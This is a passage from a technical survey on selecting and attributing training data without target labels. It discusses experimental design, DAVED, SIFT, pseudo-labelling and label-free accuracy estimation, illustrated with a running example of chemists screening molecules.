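*Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested distance-based selection for a buyer who has no labels. In this marketplace, sellers jointly train a model without handing over their raw data. To compute the distance privately, the buyer and sellers each mix their data with the same set of random points and share the result.

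The task was to estimate a child's bone age in months from an X-ray of the hand. Li and colleagues turned each image into features with CLIP and gave the buyer 50 unlabelled test images. They scored 1,000 training images by their Wasserstein prices, kept the best ones at several budgets, and trained a regression model on them. They report a lower test error than competing methods.

In a second experiment, a buyer with 300 unlabelled test images chose how much data to take from each of three sellers, who held images of children of different ages. Li and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the shares to reduce the Wasserstein distance, and the test error fell as they did so.

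These results show that matching inputs can work when the labels are consistent. All the images came from one dataset, so the Alder and Birch problem did not arise, and similar X-rays probably belonged to children of similar bone age. In another experiment, which used a labelled validation set, Li and colleagues mislabelled 20% of one seller's images and 5% of another's. Their method gave the least weight to the seller with the most errors. It must have used the labels to do this, because all three sellers' images followed the same distribution. Their error bound also includes the joint error of the best single model, which has the same role as λ and does not shrink when the distance does.

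Learning features that make source and target inputs look alike doesn't remove this term either. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues construct a case in which the features match and the source error is small, but the model still fails on the target.

Resemblance to the test inputs can also be a poor basis for choosing training data, because twenty near-copies of one candidate may add little information beyond the first. Experimental design methods instead choose molecules by how much uncertainty they would remove.

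### Shifts of unknown type

Each correction so far requires the chemists to say what kind of shift they face, which they could avoid if they had enough labels from the target. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn a weight for each training example by calculating how a small change in the weight would alter the final model's loss on labelled target examples. They applied this to about 155,000 human judgements of which of two chatbot replies was better. On a held-out set of science, mathematics and coding questions, test loss was 0.578, against 0.619 for selection with TRAK. But learning the weights required 6,796 labelled target comparisons, and even their smaller target set had 3,000.

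*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels for individual examples. The method weights each combination of input and label by its probability in the target divided by its probability in the training data. This covers any kind of shift, as long as the training data includes every combination that occurs in the target. It estimates these weights from two small batches of target inputs with different, known shares of positives.

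For example, a quick screen with random errors might sort some candidates into a promising batch with 60% actives and an unpromising one with 20%. Suppose a certain chemical family makes up 10% of the promising batch and 4% of the unpromising one. If a and b are the family's shares among actives and inactives, then

0.6a + 0.4b = 0.10 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.04

which gives a = 0.16 and b = 0.01. If 40% of all candidates are active, a member of this family has about a 91% chance of being active, although nobody has tested one reliably.

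The method requires the actives in both batches to come from the same distribution, and the inactives to do so too. The chemists would also have to know the screen's error rates well enough to calculate the share of actives in each batch. Kumagai and colleagues accept this requirement because the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. Chemists who know the shares can distinguish cases that look identical from the inputs alone. For example, if every label were reversed, the promising batch would contain 40% actives instead of 60%. One reliable measurement from the new assay would be enough to choose between Alder and Birch.

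## Choosing data that reduces uncertainty at the test inputs

Experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with planning measurements, accounts for how closely the training molecules resemble both the candidates and each other. The chemists calculate how uncertain predictions for the candidates would be after training on a given set of molecules, then choose the set that leaves the least uncertainty. In linear regression, they can do this without labels for either the candidates or the training molecules.

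### Calculating the variance of a prediction

Suppose a molecule's measured potency is a weighted sum of its features plus random noise with variance σ². The chemists measure some molecules and estimate the weights by least squares. If they measured the same molecules again, different noise would change the estimated weights and therefore the prediction for a candidate. The variance of the prediction measures how much it would change.

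To calculate it, write x for a molecule's list of features and add up the matrices xxᵀ over all the chosen molecules. Call the sum M. The least-squares weights are M⁻¹ times the sum of each molecule's features multiplied by its measured potency, and their errors have covariance matrix σ²M⁻¹. For a candidate with features x₀, this gives

variance of the prediction = σ² × x₀ᵀM⁻¹x₀

The expected squared error on a new measurement of the candidate is larger than this by σ², which no choice of training data can remove.

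The measured potencies do not appear in the formula. The noise variance does, but it scales the result by the same factor for every choice of molecules, so the chemists can compare choices without knowing it. A V-optimal design is the choice within a budget that gives the lowest average variance at the inputs of interest.

Suppose there are two features, and the chemists already have ten molecules with features (1, 0) and one with features (0, 1). M is then a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1. The candidate is x₀ = (0, 1), so its potency depends only on the second weight. The variance of its prediction, leaving out the factor σ², is 1. The table shows the effect of adding one more molecule.

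| Features of the added molecule | Variance at the candidate |
|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0.524 |
| (1, 0) | 1 |

The molecule (1, 1) is almost as useful as an exact copy of the candidate, although it looks different. The chemists already know the first weight well from ten measurements, so they can subtract its contribution and learn about the second. If they had a hundredth as much information about the first weight, adding (1, 1) would lower the variance only to 0.917. Measuring (1, 0) doesn't help at all, because it gives information only about the first weight.

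### Why the sign no longer matters

A standard matrix identity gives the effect of adding one molecule x without inverting a new matrix:

reduction in variance = (x₀ᵀM⁻¹x)² / (1 + xᵀM⁻¹x)

For (1, 1), this is 1/2.1 = 0.476, which matches the table.

The quantity x₀ᵀM⁻¹x is the similarity from the attribution formula, with M in place of H. That formula multiplies the similarity by the test and training residuals, so the chemists need the test label to get the sign right. Here there are no residuals, and the similarity is squared. The similarity's sign shows whether a high potency for x would raise or lower the prediction for x₀, but the chemists learn the same amount either way. A molecule with features (0, −1) would also lower the variance to 0.5.

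The score also changes as the chemists choose more data. One copy of (0, 1) lowers the variance from 1 to 0.5, but a second copy lowers it only to 0.333. Adding up each copy's separate effect, as people usually do with attribution scores, would give a variance of zero.

However, a squared score is never negative. In this model, adding data never increases the variance, so no training example counts as harmful and the chemists have no reason to delete data they already own. The criterion is useful when each example requires something, such as money, a laboratory test or computing time for a fine-tuning step.

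### Buying data with DAVED

DAVED applies V-optimal design to a buyer who has unlabelled test inputs, a budget and access to sellers' data. Finding the best set exactly is computationally intractable for a large pool, so Lu and colleagues allow fractional weights and improve them step by step:

1. Give every training example the same weight, and compute M⁻¹ for the weighted pool.
2. Score each example by its average squared similarity to the test inputs, x₀ᵀM⁻¹x, divided by its price.
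3. Take the example with the highest score, increase its weight, and shrink all the others. Choose the size of this change that lowers the average variance most.
4. Update M⁻¹ with the matrix identity, and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, draw examples at random with probabilities given by the weights until the budget runs out.

The paper recommends running two to five times as many rounds as there are examples to buy. For a version with fixed step sizes, the paper proves under some assumptions that the average variance approaches the lowest possible value as the number of purchases grows. This guarantee covers the variance in the linear model, not the test error.

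Sellers can score their own data, which solves a problem for data markets, where a buyer who has already seen the data may no longer want to pay for it. For images and text, the features come from a general-purpose model such as CLIP or GPT-2. A single-step variant computes the scores once and buys the top-ranked examples.

The table gives the mean squared error of a linear regression trained on the purchased data, averaged over 100 buyers and several budgets. The Gaussian data are artificial. MIMIC contains intensive-care records, which the model uses to predict the length of a patient's stay. RSNA is the set of children's hand X-rays. KNN Shapley is a fast version of Data Shapley for nearest-neighbour models.

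| Method | Gaussian (1,000 examples) | MIMIC (1,000) | MIMIC (35,000) | RSNA (12,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.38 | 301.0 | 283.7 | 1309.1 |
| Data Shapley | 0.87 | 294.9 | too slow | too slow |
| KNN Shapley | 1.55 | 175.7 | 229.6 | 1387.0 |
| Data-OOB | 1.24 | 169.7 | 215.6 | 1020.3 |
| DAVED, single step | 0.58 | 277.4 | 659.9 | 900.2 |
| DAVED | 0.37 | 206.7 | 171.4 | 785.2 |

DAVED's large lead on the Gaussian data is unsurprising because the labels there really are a weighted sum of the features, with very little noise. The RSNA result is better evidence. Taking square roots gives a typical error of about 28 months of bone age with DAVED and 36 months with random selection.

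On the smaller MIMIC pool, four methods beat DAVED: Data-OOB, KNN Shapley, an influence estimate and LAVA. (The published table marks DAVED's result as second best, but it is fifth.) With 35,000 records, DAVED came first. Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The variance formula is only a rough guide in both cases, because it requires at least as many training examples as features. MIMIC has 48 features, and the buyers bought one to ten records.

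The single-step variant did much worse than random selection on the larger MIMIC pool, probably because it never updates its scores and so can fill its whole selection with near-copies of one record.

DAVED chose a new training set for each buyer's single test input, while the validation-based methods used 100 labelled examples from the general population and never saw the test input. Some of DAVED's advantage may therefore also come from this tailoring, which has little to do with labels. The error generally rose when buyers had more test inputs, and Lu and colleagues recommend a limit of eight per purchase. With 300 candidates, the chemists would need at least 38 separate purchases and 38 models.

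Lu and colleagues expect a buyer's inputs to look different from most of the sellers' data, but their benchmark draws both from the same distribution. It therefore shows that DAVED can choose data for an individual input, but doesn't test how DAVED performs under distribution shift.

### Choosing fine-tuning data for one prompt

Researchers have applied the same idea to fine-tuning a language model separately for each prompt. The usual method finds the texts nearest to the prompt in a large collection and trains the model briefly on each before running it on the prompt. These texts can repeat the same information. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that asks for Michael Jordan's age and how many children he has. The two nearest sentences state his age and his date of birth. The paper's method, SIFT, chooses the sentence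 about his age and one about his children.

SIFT represents each text by an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers from a separate language model, scaled to length one. The similarity between two texts is the product of their embeddings. Let k be the list of the chosen texts' similarities to the prompt, and let K be the matrix of their similarities to each other. The remaining uncertainty about the response is

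uncertainty = 1 − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k

Apart from a constant factor, this is x₀ᵀM⁻¹x₀ with λ added to each diagonal entry of M. With this addition, the formula also works when there are fewer examples than features. SIFT repeatedly chooses the text that would lower the uncertainty most.

Suppose one text has a similarity of 0.9 to the prompt, and a second has a similarity of 0.4 to the prompt and 0 to the first text. After choosing the first, should SIFT choose it again or choose the second?

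| λ | First text only | First text twice | First and second texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.198 | 0.194 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.926 | 0.865 | 0.912 |

With a small λ, one use of the first text is enough, and the second text is much more valuable. With a large λ, each training step teaches the model only a little, so repeating the most relevant text is better, and SIFT may choose it more than once.

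In the main experiment, the collection was the training part of the Pile, a dataset of 210 million text sequences, and the prompts came from its test part. For each prompt, SIFT chose 50 of the 200 nearest texts, with λ = 0.01, and the model took one training step on each chosen text. Hübotter and colleagues measured bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table gives the results for GPT-2, a small language model, as a percentage of its score before fine-tuning.

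| Source of the prompts | 50 nearest texts | Nearest text 50 times | SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test set | 78.3 | 133.3 | 73.5 |
| Grant applications | 84.9 | 91.6 | 53.8 |
| GitHub code | 42.1 | 53.2 | 30.0 |
| Wikipedia | 66.3 | 121.2 | 62.7 |
| Court opinions | 64.1 | 122.4 | 64.0 |

SIFT did at least as well as retrieving the nearest texts on every part of the Pile, within the margin of error. The largest gain, on grant applications, is among the least certain, with a standard error of 8.9 points. SIFT's uncertainty estimates had a correlation of about 0.4 with the model's actual error, so they were somewhat useful for deciding when to stop training.

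These results are a weaker test of selection without labels than they may seem. The model was tested on predicting the prompt, so the words of the prompt are the labels. SIFT chose the training data using an embedding of the prompt, which may have contained some information about those labels. Retrieving the nearest texts had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two methods is still fair. The chemists, however, have no such information about a candidate's activity.

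The prompts and the training texts in the Pile experiment come from the same collection, so it does not test a shift between assays either. A single prompt is much narrower than the collection, but the rules for continuing a Wikipedia article are the same in both.

### When the target is outside the pool

Active learning studies which inputs to label next. Most of its methods try to improve a model everywhere. MacKay (1992) proposed choosing measurements to reduce uncertainty at particular inputs instead. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven et al., 2024) develops this idea for cases where the inputs of interest may lie outside the set one can sample from.

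One rule minimises the total variance of the predictions at the target inputs, as V-optimal design does. Another minimises their joint entropy, a measure of uncertainty that accounts for how the predictions depend on each other. If two target inputs are nearly identical, the total variance counts the uncertainty about them twice, while the joint entropy counts most of it only once.

Hübotter and colleagues prove that, after n measurements, the variance at a target input is at most

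irreducible variance + C × γ / √n

The irreducible variance is the variance that would remain even if one knew the function exactly at every input in the pool. For example, if every molecule in the pool has features (1, 0), no number of measurements will determine the second weight. γ is the most information that n measurements from the pool could provide about the targets, and C is a constant. For many common models, γ grows slowly enough with n that the second term shrinks to zero.

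Before measuring anything, the chemists could therefore calculate whether their old molecules are suitable for predicting a new chemical family. But the proof assumes that they know the noise level and the kernel, the function that describes how strongly the values at two inputs tend to vary together. It also assumes that the benefit of each measurement shrinks, at least approximately, as the chosen set grows.

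Hübotter and colleagues tested their methods on pools that differed from the target. In one experiment, the pool contained handwritten digits from 0 to 9, but the model only had to recognise 3, 6 and 9. In another, the pool contained 100 categories of photographs, and the model had to recognise ten. The selection methods were given unlabelled images from the target categories. Both rules led to higher accuracy than random selection and methods that selected images only for similarity or only for variety. The entropy rule selected images from the target categories at more than twice the rate of a simple similarity search.

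The photographs in these tests kept the same label wherever they appeared, and the pool contained all the target categories. The results therefore support the method when much of the pool is irrelevant, but the tests did not cover pools whose labels come from a different assay.

### Attribution by lost information

Uncertainty can also serve as the basis for an attribution score. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score a set of training examples by how much the entropy of a prediction would rise if they were removed. For a normal distribution, entropy is half the logarithm of the variance plus a constant, so the score is

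score = ½ log(variance without the examples / variance with all the data)

In the two-feature example, suppose the pool includes two extra copies of (0, 1). The variance at the candidate is 0.333. Removing one copy raises it to 0.5, for a score of 0.20, and removing both raises it to 1, for a score of 0.55. The pair's score is more than twice the score for one copy because either copy can partly replace the other.

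To apply this to a neural network, Tailor and colleagues approximate it by a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's output, much as TRAK does. They treat classification as regression, so the variance doesn't depend on the labels. Removing each set from a large pool takes a lot of computation, so they also use a simpler score, which measures how much the entropy would fall if the model trained on the chosen examples alone. When the noise is large, both scores rank sets by the sum of their examples' squared similarities to the test input.

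Tailor and colleagues compare their score to RelatIF, an older method that divides an influence score by the square roots of the two examples' influences on themselves. Square roots are positive, so this division cancels the sizes of the residuals but not their signs. The ratio still changes sign when the test residual does, so the chemists would still need the label, although Tailor and colleagues write that the residuals cancel and the ratio doesn't depend on the labels. The entropy score avoids the sign change because it squares the similarity.

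In one experiment, they selected 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, using 500 test images as the target, and measured accuracy on the other test images. The simpler entropy score gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for random selection and 15.7% for TRAK. TRAK did poorly partly because it chose too many images from some classes. Requiring equal numbers from each class improved its accuracy substantially, but the simpler entropy score still did better. The score based on removal did much worse than the simpler one, which is understandable because an example can be hard to replace for one prediction without being useful for many.

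The theory needs no test labels, but these experiments used them. A classifier has one output for each class, and the gradient features depend on the chosen output. In some experiments, Tailor and colleagues used the output for the correct class. In this one, they used TRAK's margin, which also depends on the correct class. They also used a separate group of labelled images to set the noise level. So it is unclear how well the method works for someone who has only the test inputs.

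### What the variance leaves out

Low variance means that repeated measurements would give nearly the same prediction, but that prediction can still be wrong, for example because the model's features are inadequate. In the earlier example with a straight line, selection with a validation set deleted the training molecule at x = 3, which made predictions for candidates at x = 4 much worse. Selecting by variance would have kept that molecule, because deleting it would raise the variance at x = 4 from 1.5σ² to 4.83σ², more than deleting any of the other three. But even with all four molecules, the line predicts a potency of 5 when the correct value is 0. If the measurements are precise, σ² is tiny, so the calculated variance is also tiny, no matter how large the error is.

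Embeddings from a large model make this kind of failure less likely because they contain many features, but they can still omit the one that matters. For example, if two molecules differ only in a detail that changes their activity, and the embedding gives them nearly the same features, the method will treat a measurement of one as a good substitute for the other.

The relation between input and label must also be the same in the training pool and the target. The datasets from Alder and Birch, the two laboratories that disagree about every molecule, have the same inputs and so get the same scores. A fluorescence assay and an assay like the new one would also get equal scores for measuring the same molecule.

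If the chemists know how the noise differs between assays, they can correct for it by dividing each molecule's contribution to M by the noise variance of its assay. In the two-feature example, a measurement of (0, 1) with four times the usual noise variance would lower the candidate's variance to 0.8 instead of 0.5. This correction assumes that the errors average out to zero. If an old assay always underestimates the potency of molecules that glow, more measurements from it will lower the model's estimated variance without correcting the error.

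In linear regression, an individual wrong label has no effect on the score either. A potency recorded in the wrong units, and so off by a factor of a thousand, reduces the calculated variance exactly as much as the correct value would. In logistic regression, labels affect the score indirectly, because each example's contribution to M is multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the fitted probability. But this factor measures how uncertain the model is about the example, not whether its label is correct.

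Another experiment by Tailor and colleagues shows that bad data can get a high score. They added a small pattern to the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images the wrong label, so the model learned to misclassify any image with the pattern. For test images with the pattern, the removal score ranked the responsible training images almost perfectly, with all 50 in its top 50. TRAK found fewer than one on average. The removal score is therefore excellent for tracing the cause of an error, but someone who used the same ranking to select training data would have kept the mislabelled images first, because they contain the most information about how the model treats the pattern.

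Ordinary label noise may do less damage. In one test, Lu and colleagues made cheaper data noisier. DAVED divides each score by the price, so it tends to favour the cheaper, noisier data, but it still had a lower error than every competing method on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, the drug reviews, Data-OOB did better than the full version of DAVED but worse than the single-step variant. A laboratory could use Data-OOB to find records to check by hand, then choose among the rest by variance.

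Because the old assays may disagree with the new one, the chemists may be safest using experimental design to decide which candidates to test first. If they can run 20 tests, they can choose the 20 molecules that would most reduce the uncertainty about the other 280. They can choose all 20 before running any tests, since the variance does not depend on the results. These labels would come from the new assay, so the chemists would not need to assume anything about the old assays. However, the 20 molecules would make a poor validation set because the chemists would have chosen them for being informative instead of drawing them at random.

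## Replacing the missing labels with predictions

A fitted model predicts the activity of every candidate, so the chemists could use its prediction in the attribution formula in place of the measured label. They could use the predicted probability directly or round it to yes or no. If the prediction comes from the same model whose training data they are scoring, the probability gives no ranking, and the rounded answer gives one that favours whatever data support the current prediction.

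### Averaging over both possible labels

For the candidate with a predicted probability of 0.8, deleting molecule A changes the loss, multiplied by n, by +0.1 if the candidate is active and by −0.4 if it is inactive. Weighting these outcomes by the model's own probabilities gives

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0

For molecule B, the average is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.4, which is also zero. Every training molecule has an average score of zero, because every score is a multiple of the test residual, which averages 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

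This holds for any network and any number of classes if the loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The gradient of −log p(y) is minus the gradient of p(y), divided by p(y). Weighting by p(y) cancels the division, so

average gradient = −(sum of the gradients of all the p(y)) = −(gradient of 1) = 0

since the probabilities always add up to one.

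If the chemists retrained the model instead of using the formula, the averages could be slightly above zero but never below it. If the candidate really had an 80% chance of being active, 0.8 would be the best possible prediction. Any deletion that changed that prediction would raise the expected loss slightly, so chemists who followed these averages would never delete anything.

Squared-error loss has the same problem, because using the predicted potency as the label makes the test residual zero. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) scores a training example by how its loss and the test example's loss vary together across many slightly perturbed models, so it also needs the test label.

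Squaring the effects before averaging gives A and B the same score, 0.04 (for A, 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.16). As in experimental design, the score measures the size of a molecule's effect but not its direction.

### Treating the prediction as correct

A hard pseudo-label is the most probable label, used as if someone had measured it. Here the pseudo-label is "active", so A looks helpful, B looks harmful, and the chemists delete B. That raises the predicted probability that the candidate is active above 0.8. If they score the data again with the new model, the pseudo-label is still "active", and they delete more molecules like B. If the candidate is in fact inactive, no step in this loop can reveal it.

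Even if the pseudo-label is right 80% of the time, the expected gain from deleting B is zero, because deleting it lowers the loss by 0.1 when the label is right and raises it by 0.4 when the label is wrong. Errors are also hard to notice in a total over many candidates. In the earlier example of ten candidates with predictions of 0.9, one inactive molecule cancelled the other nine and brought A's score to zero. With pseudo-labels, all ten count in A's favour, and its score is 0.5.

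Whether pseudo-labels help depends on calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the molecules it assigns a probability of 0.8 turn out to be active. Let q be the true share of actives among molecules with predicted probability p. The correct average residual is p − q, while the pseudo-label "active" gives p − 1, which is always negative. The two have the same sign only if q is larger than p, meaning the model is underconfident.

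A model can be underconfident if the pool contains many randomly flipped labels, and pseudo-labels then correctly favour data that make it more confident. Overconfidence is more common under distribution shift. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that models typically become somewhat overconfident on shifted inputs. If the model gave a label 80% probability where only 60% of examples had that label, every pseudo-label score would have the wrong sign on average.

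### Labels from another source

Suppose a different labeller gives the candidate a probability r of being active. Averaging over r instead of p makes the test residual p − r. The score has the right sign whenever r lies on the same side of p as the true share q, so even a quite inaccurate labeller can give the right sign. If r is 0.5, the average effect of deleting A is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.15, which correctly marks A as harmful if the true share is any value below 0.8.

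All the information comes from the disagreement between the labeller and the model. A second model trained on the same old assays would probably repeat their errors, so the chemists would do better with a physical simulation of how each molecule fits the enzyme, or a model trained on measurements that are not in the pool.

Agreement between labellers is more informative when their errors are independent. Two labellers that are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors agree on 68% of molecules, and their shared answer is right 94% of the time. If they make the same errors, they always agree and are still right only 80% of the time.

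Another common remedy is to keep only confident predictions. This removes many wrong labels, but it works poorly for attribution because a confident prediction has a small residual. A candidate pseudo-labelled "active" has a residual of size 0.05 if its prediction is 0.95, and 0.45 if its prediction is 0.55. The chemists would therefore keep the candidates that affect the scores least, which are also likely to be the ones most like the old data.

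### The cost of wrong pseudo-labels

The best evidence comes from domain adaptation, in which researchers adjust a trained model to a new distribution, often by training it on pseudo-labelled target inputs. Scoring old data uses pseudo-labels differently, but in both cases a wrong pseudo-label pushes the model toward the wrong label.

Shen, Bu and Wornell (2023), in *On Balancing Bias and Variance in Unsupervised Multi-Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound on how far the target loss can exceed the training loss on pseudo-labelled data. Leaving out constants, it is

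√(label mismatch + feature mismatch) + √(model complexity / number of pseudo-labels)

The label mismatch measures how much the pseudo-labels differ from the true labels, and the feature mismatch measures how poorly the pseudo-labelled inputs represent the target. Using more pseudo-labels shrinks only the last term. Discarding doubtful pseudo-labels can reduce the label mismatch, but it leaves fewer examples and can make them less representative.

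Shen and colleagues tested this on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles. Models trained on three styles had to classify pictures in the fourth without any labels for it. Averaged over the four styles, the original models together reached 68.1% accuracy, and adapting them with pseudo-labels raised this to 77.1%. When they used the true labels to keep only the correct pseudo-labels, accuracy rose to 90.0%, a larger gain than the pseudo-labels had given without this filtering.

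In *Analysis of Pseudo-Labeling for Online Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation*, Schlachter, Fuss and Yang (2025) adapted a model trained on computer-generated pictures of objects to photographs. They controlled how many photographs were used and how many of the pseudo-labels were correct. They chose wrong labels to imitate real mistakes, such as the most probable incorrect class. The table gives accuracy in one of their settings, where the model could also answer "unknown". Without adaptation, accuracy was 17.1%.

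| Correct pseudo-labels | Accuracy using 10% of the photographs | Accuracy using all the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| 70% | 31.0% | 35.1% |
| 80% | 48.2% | 60.5% |
| 90% | 70.9% | 82.0% |
| 100% | 83.0% | 91.9% |

Adapting with a tenth of the photographs and perfect labels worked slightly better than using all of them with 10% of the labels wrong. Across their three settings, Schlachter and colleagues conclude that at least 70% of the pseudo-labels must be correct for adaptation with cross-entropy to help. This figure may not apply to other tasks, because the failures came largely from the model classifying nearly everything as "unknown". A contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of photographs with the same pseudo-label and pushes apart the features of photographs with different ones, still helped with far more errors. With enough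 photographs, it gave some benefit when 30% of the pseudo-labels were correct, though it reached only 75.6% with perfect labels.

### Attributing a loss that needs no label

Self-supervised learning trains a model on tasks whose answers are known without anyone labelling the data. For example, the model can learn to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same photograph. An attribution method can use the same kind of task.

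In *Where Did Your Model Learn That?*, Harilal, Rege and colleagues (2024) replace the prediction loss with the distance between the features of an image and those of a copy with added noise. They then apply the usual influence formula, but only to measure each image's effect on its own loss. In a simple linear model, the size of this score is proportional to the squared distance that the noise moves the features. A high score marks an image whose features are unstable under noise.

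Scores from independent training runs had correlations above 0.96. In a dataset of 100 kinds of object, the highest-scoring images mostly had plain white or black backgrounds. Near-duplicates tended to score low, and with one training method the five lowest-scoring car images all showed the same car.

Deleting the highest-scoring images and retraining improved accuracy on a later labelled classification task for all three self-supervised methods tested. Doing the same for an ordinary classifier, with supervised scores, reduced accuracy. Harilal and colleagues suggest that plain backgrounds led the self-supervised models to treat unrelated objects as similar. They have no theory connecting stable features to accuracy on the later task, and they leave the effect of one image on another to future work.

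The chemists could use this approach to clean a large collection of structures before training a general model of molecules. They would have to choose alterations that leave a molecule's activity unchanged. Writing the same structure in a different notation is safe, but removing an atom might not be. The scores are computed without the labels, so they can't help the chemists decide which assay to trust.

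### Deciding how much to delete

However the chemists rank their training data, they still have to decide how much to delete. A rule that deletes every example with a negative score would discard about half the pool even if the scores were pure noise. The chemists can instead train several models, for instance with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the data removed, and keep the best one. To compare the models fairly, they need an estimate of each model's accuracy on the candidates.

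If covariate shift holds and the old assay covers every kind of candidate, the chemists can use importance-weighted cross-validation. They divide their labelled data into parts and hold out each part in turn. Each time, they score the remaining molecules, delete some based on their scores, and retrain on what is left. They then weight the results on the held-out molecules so that those molecules match the candidates. The scoring must not use the held-out labels, or the comparison will favour heavy deletion.

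Suppose the held-out data contain 80 molecules from group A, with weight 0.25, and 20 from group B, with weight 4.

| Training data | Correct in group A | Correct in group B | Unweighted accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 68 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 82% | 73% |
| 20% deleted | 70 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 83% | 69.5% |

Weighting reverses the decision, which is right if most of the candidates are from group B. But the reversal is due entirely to one molecule in that group. Choosing among five cut-offs is less likely to overfit than choosing among all possible subsets, but a few heavily weighted molecules can still determine the choice by chance.

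### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's predictions on the unlabelled candidates. The simplest uses the model's average confidence as the estimate, where confidence is the probability the model gives its chosen answer. If the model is overconfident, the estimate is too high.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which requires less of the model. Suppose the model classifies 80 of 100 validation molecules correctly. The chemists find the confidence level that exactly 80 of the 100 exceed, say 0.7. If 195 of the 300 candidates also exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 65%. This assumes that the share of molecules above the threshold equals the model's accuracy on the candidates, as it does on the validation set.

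On new photographs collected to match ImageNet, the best version of ATC was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. It did worse when the photographs showed subtypes absent from the training data, with errors of 11.4 points on one set of living things and 18.3 on a set of objects. A new chemical family among the candidates could cause the same problem.

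Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate the accuracy of every classifier unless the assumptions about the shift completely determine the target's label probabilities. For example, suppose half of the old molecules are active, and one chemical family contains 90% of the actives and 30% of the inactives. The model predicts that molecules in the family are active and all others are inactive. Among the new candidates, 84% belong to the family. The chemists would see the same data under either kind of shift, but the model's accuracy on the candidates would be 77% under covariate shift and 88% under label shift, which implies that 90% of the candidates are active.

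### Estimating accuracy from agreement

People have estimated a network's error rate by how often two networks trained from different random starting points disagree. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a more reliable pattern by comparing many networks. When they plotted each network's accuracy on the original distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one, the points often lay close to a straight line. In those cases, the corresponding points for agreement between pairs of networks lay on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so one can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict accuracy on the shifted distribution.

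The line appears after a probit transformation, which converts each percentage to a position on the normal curve. If the fitted slope is 0.8 and the intercept is −0.2, a network with 90% validation accuracy has a transformed value of 1.28. The line gives a transformed target value of 0.8 × 1.28 − 0.2 = 0.82, which corresponds to about 79% accuracy.

The pattern held on six of the eight shifts in their main comparison, and on those six the predictions were within about two points on average. On the other two, images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. Scattered agreement is therefore a partial warning that the estimate is doubtful. The matching lines appeared only for neural networks, so chemists who use random forests couldn't rely on them. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and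 colleagues, 2023) studies mathematically when a related pattern holds in a simplified regression model.

The check can't detect concept shift. If the new assay reversed every label, the networks would make the same predictions and agree just as often, so the estimate would still look sound.

Li and colleagues compared several estimators on 18 image settings. Their own method, FRAP, blends the model's predictions with those of CLIP, giving more weight to whichever is more confident, and measures how well the model agrees with the blend. It then sets a threshold on validation data, as ATC does. The optimal-transport method in the table measures how far the predicted probabilities on the target are from the validation labels, as *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) explains. It therefore works best when class shares stay the same.

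| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between two networks | 14.87 |
| Average confidence | 12.30 |
| ATC | 8.45 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 6.72 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 |

No method was the most accurate on every dataset. On handwritten digits, average confidence was off by 2.0 points and FRAP by 12.4, while on one set of natural photographs, average confidence was off by 11.5 and FRAP by 2.1. Using CLIP's predictions as the correct labels gave an average error of 10.3 points. FRAP's average error was 8.1 points even when random predictions replaced CLIP's, so much of its accuracy seems to come from its other steps.

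An error of six or seven points is large compared with the effect of data selection, which is often a point or two. The error might not matter if the estimate were too high by the same amount for every cut-off, but selection can change the error. Suppose 90% of the pool comes from fluorescence assays, and the chemists delete the records that contradict those assays. Networks trained on the rest will probably be more confident and agree more often, even if the new assay matches the deleted records. Both kinds of estimate could therefore rise when the deletions have made the networks less accurate on the new assay. Baek and colleagues fitted their lines to networks trained on the same data, so their results don't show whether the method can choose between training sets.

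### Buying a few target labels

A few real measurements can settle questions that no amount of unlabelled data can. Suppose the chemists randomly choose 20 candidates with predictions near 0.8 and test them. If only nine are active, the average residual is 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.11. The chemists would then know that the model overestimates activity for this kind of molecule and that its predictions should be corrected downwards. Twenty labels are enough to estimate one or two such averages, but not to search over thousands of training subsets.

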